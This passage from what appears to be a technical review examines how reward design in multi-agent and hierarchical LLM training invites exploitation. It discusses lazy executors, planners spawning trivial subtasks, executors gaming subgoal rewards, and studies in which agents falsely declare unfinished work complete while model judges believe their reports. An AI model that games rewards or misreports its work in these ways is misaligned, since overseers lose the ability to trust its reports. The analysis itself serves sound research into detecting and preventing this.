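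Liu and Jing call both remedies stopgaps because they hold the stopping probability down without removing the cause of its rise. This criticism is fair for the deliberation cost but less fair for the Termination Critic, because the latter removes the task reward from the stopping rule. Liu and Jing say their proof covers only rules trained on reward, and they leave open whether either remedy can be shown to help.

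The language-model systems below do not use option-critic's termination rule, so its drift towards single steps doesn't directly carry over to them. They still share the underlying problem, because a reward for the final answer is the same whether the planner, the executor or both did the work.

### An executor that learns to do nothing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this problem in ReMA, an existing system for solving mathematical questions. A planner (the "meta-thinking agent") breaks each question down and comments on progress, taking turns with an executor (the "reasoning agent") that does the calculations. One model plays both roles under different instructions. Training uses a version of GRPO that gives every turn in a run the same advantage, based only on the final answer.

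After training, the executor often returned nothing or repeated what the planner had written. In one example, the task is to count the arrangements of the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner does the whole calculation itself, but accounts for the repeated L and not the repeated E, and gets 7!/2! = 2,520. The executor returns nothing. The planner then writes that the problem is finished, and the executor copies out 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

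#### Measuring who contributes

Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* to measure each role's contribution. They blocked the model's attention to one turn and measured how much its predictions for the next turn changed. A small change means the turn had little influence. They compared three conditions on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

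| Condition | Executor's influence | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | substantial | 75.0% |
| After ReMA training | much lower than the planner's | 74.4% |
| ReMA training with instructions against trivial replies | partly restored, still below the untrained level | 75.6% |

The instructions in the third condition told the executor never to return a blank and the planner not to calculate the final answer. The untrained and trained pairs differ in accuracy by only three problems, which is too few to support any conclusion. The evidence for laziness is the measured influence and the blank replies.

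Influence also differs from usefulness. An executor can have a lot of influence by confidently misleading the planner, and may have very little when it correctly confirms the planner's result. The measure works here because a blank or a copy gives the planner no new information.

#### Why shared reward allows it

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the run. If two successful runs start the same way and both have an advantage of 1, but one has two turns and the other has four, each turn has a weight of 0.5 in the short run and 0.25 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces the choice that led to the short run twice as strongly as the one that led to the long run. In the first 20 steps of training, runs with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

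This explains only part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues add that a short run also receives a smaller penalty when both runs fail, but their formula implies the opposite, since each turn would be weighted −0.5 in the short run and −0.25 in the long one. So the division favours short runs among successes and long runs among failures, and its overall effect depends on how often lazy runs succeed. The shared reward is probably also part of the cause, because when the planner solves a problem alone, the executor's blank reply gets the same positive advantage as the planner's calculation.

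#### The proposed fix

Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR, changes the training in three ways:

- It no longer divides by the number of turns.
- It rewards turns that influence the next one. To make the estimate less noisy, it averages the influence of turns with nearly the same meaning across different runs.
- It lets the executor discard its earlier work and start again. This earns a reward if ignoring the earlier work makes the model more confident in a correct final answer, or less confident in a wrong one.

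The printed formula for influence has the wrong sign, presumably because of a misprint, since it gives a higher value when removing a turn makes the next one more probable. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Single model, trained | Pair, untrained | Pair, ReMA | Pair, Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
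| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

ReMA training improved the planner-executor pair at every model size, but the pair still did worse on average than a single trained model. Only Dr. MAMR training made the pair better than the single model. The executor's influence rose during Dr. MAMR training but fell almost to zero under ReMA. ReMA training later broke down, and the 7-billion-parameter model's reward dropped to zero after about 150 steps.

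Some of the improvement comes from restarts, which address a different problem from laziness. They help an executor that sticks to its early mistakes. On four of the problem sets, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.0 percent with the full method, 47.2 without restarts, 45.0 with the division by turns restored and 43.6 without the influence reward. When Zhang and colleagues told ReMA's trained executor that it could start again, accuracy rose by about 8 percent on two problem sets with no further training.

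The influence reward is itself a proxy that an executor could exploit, for instance by writing phrases that the planner tends to repeat. Dr. MAMR gives it a weight of only 0.1, so the main reward still comes from the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring each turn with a separate reward model, and training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking but give no examples of it. Their printed formula wrongly adds the score to the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of to the advantage, so a high score would not directly reinforce the turn that earned it. If their code did the same, the collapse is weak evidence of reward hacking.

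### Kimi K2.5 and the planner that works alone

Moonshot freezes its subagents' weights while the planner trains, so the subagents cannot learn to do less work, but the planner can learn to stop using them. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "serial collapse", a local optimum in which the planner does everything itself although it could delegate. Early in training, the planner divides tasks badly and has trouble combining the results, so its first attempts at delegation may do worse than working alone. If training rewards only the outcome, the planner may stop delegating before it becomes good at it.

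The planner's reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the outcome of the whole task, r_parallel rewards the creation of subagents, and r_finish is the rate at which they finish their subtasks. The creation bonus counters serial collapse but invites the spurious parallelism described earlier, which the finishing bonus is meant to prevent. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero over the course of training.

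#### Does the finishing bonus favour easy subtasks?

To see how the terms interact, suppose that r_parallel is the number of subagents divided by ten and that both weights start at 0.3. Suppose also that the planner solves 40 percent of tasks alone and 50 percent when it gives its subagents five useful subtasks, of which they finish 70 percent.

| Planner's behaviour | Outcome only | Outcome and creation bonus | All three terms |
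|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Five useful subtasks | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Ten impossible subtasks | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ten trivial subtasks | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Five useful and five trivial subtasks | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

With only the creation bonus, ten impossible subtasks earn more reward than five useful ones. The finishing bonus corrects this, but it raises the reward for trivial subtasks even more than for useful ones, since subagents finish trivial subtasks 99 percent of the time. This brings back the incentive for easy subtasks derived earlier for executor-success rewards. A finishing rate alone would not reward a planner for adding more subtasks once the rate was near 100 percent. But the creation bonus grows with the number of subagents, and trivial subtasks keep the finishing rate high, so together the two bonuses act much like a reward for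 each success.

This argument is based on the formula, because *Kimi K2.5* does not report a separate test of the finishing bonus. In the closest experiment, by Gandhi and colleagues, a bonus for the number of successful subtasks led to many easy subtasks, while a bonus for the fraction that succeeded did not. Moonshot's combination has features of both bonuses.

The answer also depends on what "finish" means. *Kimi K2.5* states that the bonus "focuses on the successful completion of assigned subtasks", and Moonshot's announcement of the model uses the same words. Zhang's survey instead describes a reward for all subagents "reaching termination". Moonshot's wording is better evidence about its own system, but its description of the reward does not specify how the training software decides that a subtask succeeded.

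If stopping were enough to earn the bonus, a subagent that gave up and reported failure would earn it too. In the example, the ten impossible subtasks would earn 1.00, as much as trivial ones, and the bonus would no longer protect against subtasks that subagents cannot do. But easy subtasks would lose most of their advantage over hard ones, because subagents would usually stop in both cases.

Reducing the bonuses to zero removes the reward for spurious parallelism, as the "outcome only" column shows, but it doesn't necessarily remove the habit. Five useful subtasks now earn 0.50 with or without the five trivial ones, so the reward doesn't discourage a planner that has already learned to add trivial subtasks. If the bonuses are reduced too early, the planner may fall back to working alone, and if they are reduced too late, the useless habits may already be firmly established. Moonshot has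 not published its schedule for reducing the bonuses, and Zhang's survey found no general theory for choosing one.

#### Critical steps

Moonshot's limit on steps, described earlier, applies to what it calls critical steps. A run consists of stages t = 1 to T. In each stage, the planner takes an action, which may start a group of subagents, and

critical steps = Σ (planner's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t)

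Suppose the planner takes one step to read the Django bug report, one to start three parallel subagents that take 12, 8 and 5 steps, and one to submit the patch. Only the slowest subagent counts towards critical steps, so the run has 1 + (1 + 12) + 1 = 15 of them, although the agents took 28 steps in total. If the planner splits the 12-step subtask into two 6-step subtasks that run in parallel, the slowest subagent takes 8 steps and the number of critical steps falls to 11. The measure therefore rewards dividing the longest subtask.

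Adding five trivial two-step subagents to the original run raises the total steps to 38 but leaves the critical steps at 15. Moonshot correctly notes in its announcement that more subtasks help only if they shorten the longest path. *COLLATOR* (2026) instead counts every token the subagents read or write, giving more weight to tokens from larger models. A penalty of this kind would penalize the planner for each trivial subagent, though it would also discourage some useful parallel work.

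The choice of training tasks probably also counters serial collapse. Moonshot wrote tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time within the step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contain no instruction to delegate, but a planner that works alone on these tasks often runs out of steps, so the outcome reward can still favour delegation after the bonuses are gone.

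*Kimi K2.5* reports that the amount of parallel work rose gradually during training, which suggests that the planner did not fall back to working alone. On searches that require many separate pieces of information, a combined measure of accuracy and completeness rose from 72.8 percent with a single agent to 79.0 percent with subagents, and runs were up to 4.5 times faster. The speedup is good evidence that the subagents worked in parallel, but the higher score is weaker evidence that the planner divides tasks well, because subagents could also raise the score simply by doing more searching. Moonshot has since applied the same training method to Kimi K2.6, which can direct up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

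### Where the reward attaches

ReMA and Kimi K2.5 use different rewards, and each reward has its own typical failure. Zhang's survey groups the rewards for teams of language models into eight families, and the table lists the main risks the survey associates with each.

| Reward based on | Main risks |
|---|---|
| the team's final result | one agent does little and shares the credit |
| each agent's own result | agents specialize in subtasks they can already solve |
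| a separate standard for each role | the standards do not fit together |
| individual steps | extra steps, or steps written to please the scorer |
| use of tools | needless or faked tool calls |
| a debate or a judge | long messages, or a judge that shares the agents' errors |
| the planner's management of the work | useless parallel subagents |
| a mixture of these | one term outweighs the others |

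ReMA belongs in the table's first row, and Kimi K2.5 belongs in the last because it combines a reward for the team's result with two for managing the work. The survey bases these risks partly on reported failures and partly on argument, so the table shows what to look for but not how often each failure occurs. The survey also says that the division of labour can disappear under a shared reward when one subagent is slightly better than the rest, because the planner may send it nearly everything.

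### Why records of past runs are not enough

To train a planner to delegate well, developers need to know how much each delegation contributed. Zhang's survey explains that comparing past runs with and without delegation doesn't measure this. The planner chose when to delegate, so the two groups of runs also differ in other ways.

Suppose a planner mostly delegates on hard tasks. The invented figures below give the number of tasks solved.

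| Tasks | With delegation | Without delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Hard | 32 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| All | 51 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

Delegation raises the success rate from 90 to 95 percent on easy tasks and from 20 to 40 percent on hard ones. Yet the overall rate is 51 percent for delegated tasks and 76 percent for the rest, because more of the delegated tasks were hard. Separating the tasks by difficulty corrects the comparison here, but only because the planner sometimes worked alone on hard tasks. If it had always delegated them, the records would not show how often it succeeded at them without delegation.

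In a real run, comparing delegation with no delegation would require starting both from the same files and history, but a long run rarely reaches exactly the same point twice. Zhang's survey concludes that an analyst cannot identify the effect of a delegation from records alone unless the records cover both choices or the analyst makes further assumptions. As of May 2026, the survey found no method that estimates what would have happened if the planner had not created a subagent.

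A reward based on actual runs could settle the question, although the survey claims that none could. Training software can copy the state just before the decision, continue with the delegation in some copies and without it in others, and compare the results. The obstacle is the amount of computation, because such comparisons need many runs, and a run of Kimi K2.5 can have up to 1,500 steps and many delegations to test.

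Some newer methods make limited comparisons of this kind during training. *E³-Orch* (2026) keeps the executors frozen, splits runs at the planner's decisions and tries the alternatives. Its reward combines task performance, cost and plan completeness, which means that the plan is well formed and can be executed. A plan made of trivial subtasks could be complete in this sense, so the other two terms have to discourage such plans. *COLLATOR* combines a reward for the whole plan with comparisons of its individual parts. Both methods give the planner more specific feedback than a single reward for the whole run, which in ReMA gave a blank reply as much credit as the calculation that solved the problem.

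## How executors collect subgoal rewards without progress on the task

A reward for each completed subgoal can encourage an executor to do useless work, even when every completion check is accurate. If the first subgoal for the Django bug is to write a failing test, the executor could write the test, delete it and write it again, earning the reward twice for one test. The table lists this behaviour and four related ones.

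| What the executor does | Why it earns reward | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves a subgoal and waits | reward arrives at every step while the check passes | reward only changes in progress |
| Undoes a subgoal and achieves it again | each pass earns reward and the undoing costs nothing | deduct reward for lost progress |
| Skips to later subgoals | each subgoal earns reward separately | credit only an unbroken run of subgoals |
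| Takes many extra actions | extra actions are free and occasionally help | charge for actions beyond a normal number |
| Keeps working on a solved task | stopping earns little or no credit | reward the executor for declaring that it has finished |

### Potential-based shaping

In a well-known experiment from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such "bugs" to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

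F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies a reward by γ once for each step it lies in the future.

Suppose Φ is the share of the Django plan's four stages that are complete, and γ = 0.9. Writing the failing test raises Φ from 0 to 0.25 and earns 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.225. Deleting the test earns 0.9 × 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which is discounted to −0.225 because it comes one step later, so the loop of writing and deleting the test earns nothing in total. Keeping the test and doing nothing earns 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.025 per step, so waiting doesn't help either.

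The same cancellation applies to a whole run. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total after T steps as

total with shaping = total without shaping + γᵀ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

All the potentials between the first and final states cancel. The executor cannot affect the first state, so if the final term is zero, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total reward and doesn't change which policy is best. In an endless task, the final term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, designers can make it zero by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

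Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other reward added to moves between states may change the best policy, apart from simple rescaling. The guarantee concerns totals, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive reward. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of a run, such as the number of subgoals achieved so far.

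#### When the final potential is not zero

Suppose the executor earns 1 for repairing the bug, with no discounting. One policy works through all four stages and repairs the bug in 30 percent of runs. Another completes only two stages, spends the remaining steps on the patch, and repairs the bug in 45 percent. With a final potential of zero, their average totals are 0.30 and 0.45. If the final state keeps its potential, the totals become 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 and 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, and training favours the worse policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the final state's potential is a problem because the agent's actions help determine that state.

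Setting the final potential to zero also has a drawback. When only reaching the goal earns reward, every run that misses it gets the same total, however close it came, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes. In standard GRPO, exact shaping without discounting would have no effect, because it would add the same constant to every run in a group, and subtracting the group's average would remove it. Exact shaping can help only if training gives separate credit to separate steps.

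### Cumulative and net-progress rewards

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin et al., 2026) compares a reward for current progress with a reward for changes in progress. The models work through a series of images with tools such as text recognition. Each image disappears from the prompt when the model moves to the next, so the model must save what it will need later. In one task, the model must identify which of several images contained a particular word. The subgoals include reading the text in each image, saving it, retrieving the records and answering.

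In this system, a program rather than a planner derives the subgoals from the image annotations, and the model never receives the list. A subgoal counts as verified only if its evidence is valid and all its prerequisites hold. Progress is the share of subgoals currently verified. The net-progress reward for an action is the change in this share, minus the value of one average subgoal if the action was an error. The cumulative reward instead gives the model the entire current share at every step.

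If the model verifies a subgoal at step 3 of a 20-step episode and keeps it verified, it receives the cumulative reward 18 times, once at each step from 3 to 20, but the net-progress reward only once. This difference also affects when the model should answer. Suppose there are ten subgoals, the last of which is the answer, the model can verify one per step, and answering ends the episode. The totals are as follows.

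| Behaviour | Cumulative reward | Net-progress reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at step 10 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Waits and answers at step 20 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| Never answers | 14.4 | 0.9 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the only progress rewards that total zero over every loop are differences of potentials. Let F(a, b) be the reward when progress moves from a to b, and let h(x) be the reward for rising from 0 to x. Rising to x and falling back must total zero, so falling from x to 0 earns −h(x). The loop from 0 to a, then to b, then back to 0 must also total zero, so h(a) + F(a, b) − h(b) = 0. Therefore F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a), which is a difference of potentials.

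The difference form also limits the effect of errors in measuring progress. If each measurement is off by at most 0.05 and the starting value is exact, the net-progress total is off by at most 0.05, while the cumulative total over 20 steps could be off by as much as 1.0.

A model that verifies nine of ten subgoals keeps its 0.9 here, because the final potential is not zero. Chen and colleagues show that the highest possible total still requires a complete, error-free episode, but an imperfect policy can score well without completing any episodes. A policy that always stops after nine subgoals averages 0.9, while one that completes all ten in 80 percent of episodes and only two in the rest averages 0.84. According to their bound, an average of 0.95 with ten equal subgoals guarantees that the model completes at least half of its episodes, but an average of 0.9 does not guarantee that it completes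 any.

#### Results

Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the model completed every subgoal, including the answer.

| Progress reward in training | 500 test episodes | 200 further episodes |
|---|---|---|
| cumulative | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| none | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| net progress, ignoring prerequisites | 25.2 | 14.5 |
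| net progress | 25.8 | 15.5 |

On the 500 episodes, the net-progress reward beat the cumulative reward by 3.2 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points. It beat training with no progress reward by only ten episodes, which could be chance, and the model trained without a progress reward even verified slightly more of the subgoals on average, 54.1 percent against 51.8. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the cumulative reward than for the net-progress one.

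The cumulative reward may have done worse because it made useless actions late in an episode more probable along with useful ones. Chen and colleagues' training method makes actions with positive rewards more probable, and once the model has verified one subgoal, the cumulative reward is positive for almost any action that keeps that subgoal verified. Learning to wait for later rewards is probably not the cause, because the method evaluates each action by its immediate reward.

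With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method completed 60.0 percent of 200 episodes, compared with 48.5 percent for GRPO trained only on the final answer. Correct final answers also rose from 58.0 to 67.5 percent, so the model was not just satisfying more intermediate checks. Two partial versions of the method reached about 54 percent. One used the net-progress reward with one advantage for the whole run, and the other credited each action separately but rewarded only the answer. The progress reward and the per-action credit therefore each added about six points.

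### Crediting only an unbroken run

A reward for net progress would still let an executor skip hard subgoals and collect the reward for later ones, unless it had to complete the earlier ones first. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for mathematical problems. A language model turns a reference solution into four subproblems of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. The model being trained answers all four in one response, and software checks each answer.

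The model gets credit only for answers before its first mistake. If only the third of four answers is wrong, its results are 1, 1, 0, 1, but its rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Training then compares each answer with other attempts at the same subproblem and adjusts only the tokens of that answer. In half of the attempts, the model is given only the original problem and gets the ordinary final-result reward.

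The table compares several rewards for a 4-billion-parameter model, with accuracy averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward for the four-part attempts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| each correct subproblem | 41.9 |
| final subproblem only | 43.9 |
| unbroken run of correct subproblems | 44.2 |
| (no four-part attempts, ordinary GRPO) | 40.3 |

Rewarding every correct subproblem gave worse results than ignoring the first three, and the stricter rule removed this disadvantage. But the stricter rule beat rewarding only the final subproblem by just 0.3 points, so the intermediate rewards may have added little. Jiang and colleagues describe skipping as a potential shortcut but give no examples of the model doing it.

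The rule can also penalize correct work. In the example, the fourth answer solves the original problem but earns nothing because the third was wrong. If one of three other attempts gets all four answers right and the other two fail, the correct but uncredited answer receives an advantage of about −0.58, the same as a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous or badly written subproblem can block credit for everything after it. The prerequisites in *ViStep-RL* are more flexible, because independent subgoals earn credit separately and the model can still earn credit for a missing step by supplying it later.

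### Measuring progress from a website's database

An agent rewarded for visible activity on a website can easily collect the reward by repeatedly clicking and filling in forms, without completing a task such as placing an order. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore measure progress from the website's underlying records. They generated 500 artificial websites and repaired broken links, inconsistent data and impossible tasks before training. These repairs raised the share of tasks that an agent could complete from 48.6 to 94.8 percent.

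For each task, their software turns the completion condition into a list of necessary intermediate conditions, such as visiting a required page, creating a database record or entering the right value in it. Progress is the weighted share of these conditions that hold. An action earns

- 1 if it leaves the task complete
- plus 0.5 times the change in progress
- minus 0.2 if the website rejects an attempted change to its records
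- minus 0.01 for the step itself

The reward for change in progress leaves out the discount factor (0.99 in training), so it is not exactly potential-based. An agent that makes full progress and then undoes it gains 0.5 and loses 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, for a net gain of 0.005. But the penalties for the two steps total about 0.02, so repeating the loop still loses reward. An agent that makes full progress without completing the task would earn at most 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for a completed task before step penalties.

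A small policy with fewer than 10 million parameters completed 58.7 percent of tasks on new artificial websites when trained with the progress reward, and 42.6 percent without it. The progress reward also helped on three outside benchmarks, though only modestly on WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks (18.6 versus 14.7 percent, with overlapping error ranges).

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether runs with high progress scores tended to succeed. They scored runs from partly trained policies in three ways, using the database, visible activity and a language-model judge. A database score of 0.7 corresponded to roughly a 70 percent chance of success, while the other two methods gave high scores to many failed runs. This supports using database records to measure progress. But Zhang and colleagues used the other two scores only to grade finished runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much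 a policy would learn to exploit those scores if trained on them.

### Extra actions and failure to stop

Net-progress rewards limit the reward an executor can collect from a subgoal, but they do not by themselves limit the work it does along the way. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a 4-billion-parameter model trained to control a simulated robot arm. In each of up to 60 requests per episode, the model writes a short Python program, the software runs it, and the model reads the output. The same model decides what to do and how to do it, so the paper's results concern an executor with a fixed task.

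As training went on, the model packed more movement calls into each request. Failed episodes went from an average of 0.78 calls per request to 1.39, and successful episodes went from 0.69 to 1.05. The limit applied to requests, so the model could make more movements in each request without using up more of the limit. Some of the increase may have been sensible, since an agent with few requests should do more in each. But the increase was larger in failed episodes, so many of the extra movements probably did not help.

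Fan and colleagues responded with a penalty of 0.008 for each physical action beyond 1.5 times the usual number for the task, and 0.02 for each failed or rejected action. This is more lenient than HIPIF, which penalizes every repeated action even though a robot sometimes has to try the same grasp twice.

In an earlier run, the model also failed to stop. It solved the task but never called the function that ends the episode, and such missed finishes rose to about 20 percent of episodes. Fan and colleagues added a charge of 0.005 per request and 0.008 per physical action after the task is solved, up to a total of 0.45. The reward at the end of an episode is now

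- 1 for solving the task and declaring it finished
- 0.25 for solving it without declaring it finished
- −0.3 for declaring an unsolved task finished
- −0.1 for running out of requests, time or actions
- 0 for any other failure

On the eight hardest tasks, a failed episode can also earn a small reward for stages such as grasping, lifting and placing an object. Reaching stage d of n earns 0.15 × d / (n + 1), so the second of three stages earns 0.075. The model can earn each stage's reward only once, and placing an object counts only if the object is still in position at the end. The largest possible stage reward is 0.1125, less than half the reward for a missed finish.

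On 240 test episodes, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks the model solved from 55.4 to 73.8 percent, and the share it both solved and declared finished from 52.1 to 67.5 percent. But with longer training, the model again started failing to stop, and spent its remaining requests measuring scenes it had already solved. After about 340 rounds, it still solved around 65 percent of tasks on a smaller test set, but the share it also declared finished fell from about 60 to 44 percent. Fan and colleagues chose the model from round 300 to avoid this decline.

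#### Why the charge was not enough

Under these rewards, a model does better by sometimes declaring the task finished than by never stopping. If it assigns probability q to the task being solved, declaring it finished yields an average reward of 1.3q − 0.3. Running out of requests yields about 0.35q − 0.1, so stopping is better whenever q is above 0.21. However, one more measurement before stopping often seems worthwhile. At q = 0.95, a reliable check reduces the reward by about 0.005 but avoids a 5 percent risk of a false declaration. Avoiding that risk adds at least 0.01 to the average reward, even if the model then runs out of requests. Consistent with this trade-off, false declarations fell from 17 to 5 of the 240 test episodes after reinforcement learning, while missed finishes rose from 8 to 15.

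The way training assigns credit makes stopping harder still. A separate model, the critic, reads the exact state of the simulator and predicts the chance of success. Each request earns the change in this prediction, and the last one earns the final reward minus the last prediction. This is close to potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero. In an analysis of an earlier, larger model, a successful grasp typically raised the prediction by 0.058, while requests that only measured the scene left it almost unchanged. Once the robot has solved the task, the prediction is already close to 1, so stopping earns no credit. Fan and colleagues suggest training the critic to predict whether the model will both solve the task and declare it finished.

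### Irrelevant subgoals

None of these repairs can help if the subgoals are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the planner's subgoals for the Django bug are to add type annotations to the email module, rewrite it without loops and translate its comments into French. An executor could complete them in order, without undoing anything or wasting actions, and accurate checks on the repository would confirm every step. The executor would earn the maximum net-progress reward without fixing the bug.

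Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero would limit the harm. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the ranking of policies then stays the same whether or not the potential is correct. If the executor also earns a reward for fixing the bug, the irrelevant subgoals cannot change which policy is best, though they can still slow learning by drawing early attempts towards the email module. If the executor earns no other reward, every policy gets the same total, so the reward doesn't favor any of them.

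In all four experiments, the designers tied the subgoals to the task before training began. Every subgoal in *ViStep-RL* leads to the final answer, the websites' conditions come from the completion condition, and the robot's stages follow from where the objects must go. To test how good the subproblems need to be, Jiang and colleagues had a much weaker model write them. Accuracy was 43.0 percent, compared with 44.2 for the stronger model's subproblems and 40.3 for ordinary GRPO, so rough subproblems were still useful. But both models worked from a reference solution, which a planner does not have for a new bug.

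## How executors make a check pass when the subgoal is not achieved

An executor can also earn subgoal rewards by causing a false pass, where the completion check returns c(g) = 1 although the executor has not achieved g. In the previous section's examples, the checks were accurate but the reward combined their results badly. False passes give the reward wrong inputs, however well it combines them.

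Suppose a model judge reads the executor's report on each subgoal and gives a reward of 1 for each claim of success it accepts. It accepts every true claim and 40 percent of false ones. The executor can write a working patch for the Django bug in 30 percent of runs. If it admits its failures, its average reward is 0.30. If it claims success every time, the average rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58. Claiming success without doing any work yields 0.40, so skipping the work is better only if the step penalties for doing it exceed 0.18. The executor therefore gains from false reports on any subgoal it can fail, but it gains from skipping the work only when real success is rare or the step penalties are large.

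This judge also changes the planner's incentives. Obtaining the bug reporter's private database is impossible, so that subgoal earned nothing under an accurate check. With this judge, it earns 0.40 whenever the executor claims to have obtained the database, which is more than the patch earns with an honest executor.

How easily false passes arise depends on what the executor can influence.

| Completion check | What the executor can influence | Typical false pass |
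|---|---|---|
| a rule applied to the environment's state | the state | the state fits the rule but not its purpose |
| a test suite run beside the executor's files | the code, and sometimes the test run itself | the tests report a pass for wrong code |
| a model judge | the state and the report | the judge believes a confident account |
| the executor's own declaration | the verdict | the executor declares unfinished work complete |

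Rules applied to the state leave the executor the least room to pass a check without achieving the subgoal, but they are sometimes wrong. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such rules often disagree with what people intended and go out of date when an app changes. It reports that a judge made of four cooperating model agents trained computer-use agents at least as well as the built-in rules did, so a model judge is not always the worse choice.

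### Declaring success

Current agents often declare unfinished work complete, even when nothing in their instructions encourages it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code, and compared each final report with a log of what the agent had read. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage in its report, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the missed files.

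Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58 percent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32 percent for runs that touched every file. These rates apply to demanding tasks with large collections of files, which Smyth and colleagues chose partly because smaller collections did not reliably produce false claims.

Their most relevant experiment for planners compared runs where agents had to delegate to subagents with runs where they could not. Agents completed a larger share of reviews when they delegated, but they were no more honest about the reviews they left incomplete. Across the six models tested, agents that delegated did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of their incomplete reviews. Delegation can therefore improve the work without making the report that a completion check might rely on more honest.

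The rate of false declarations varies widely between settings. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests interfaces for controlling robots, the coding agent Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9 percent. A robot can carry out every action correctly and still not complete the task, and telling the agent which individual actions had failed lowered the share only from 87.5 to 81.2 percent in one comparison.

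*CodeActionBench* (2026) found lower rates of false success claims on robot manipulation. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 15.0 percent of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2 or 26.8 percent, depending on the software around it. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 41 failed attempts.

An agent's own testing does not always reveal that it has failed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks failed by an agent using the model Kimi K3. In 35 of them, the agent stated in its final report that it had verified every requirement. In three of these, it had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside its own work, then failed the official tests on that point.

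Agents may falsely claim success less often when another party can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the database. The agents claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but in only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. However, telecom was the only setting with a second checker, so another difference between the tasks could explain the result.

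None of these studies trained an agent on its declarations, so they do not show that a reward caused the false ones. Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations. Graders may have given higher scores to convincing reports, which would be specification gaming. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did the work they reported, so training never separated finishing a task from claiming to have finished it.

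Some evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete file reviews, so honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are merely tedious.

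### Judges that believe the report

Many model judges rely heavily on the executor's claims, though they could check those claims against the record of its actions. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by computer-using agents, with human annotators supplying the correct verdicts. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, and relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screenshots. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70 percent of the time, and the average judge was right 52 percent of the time.

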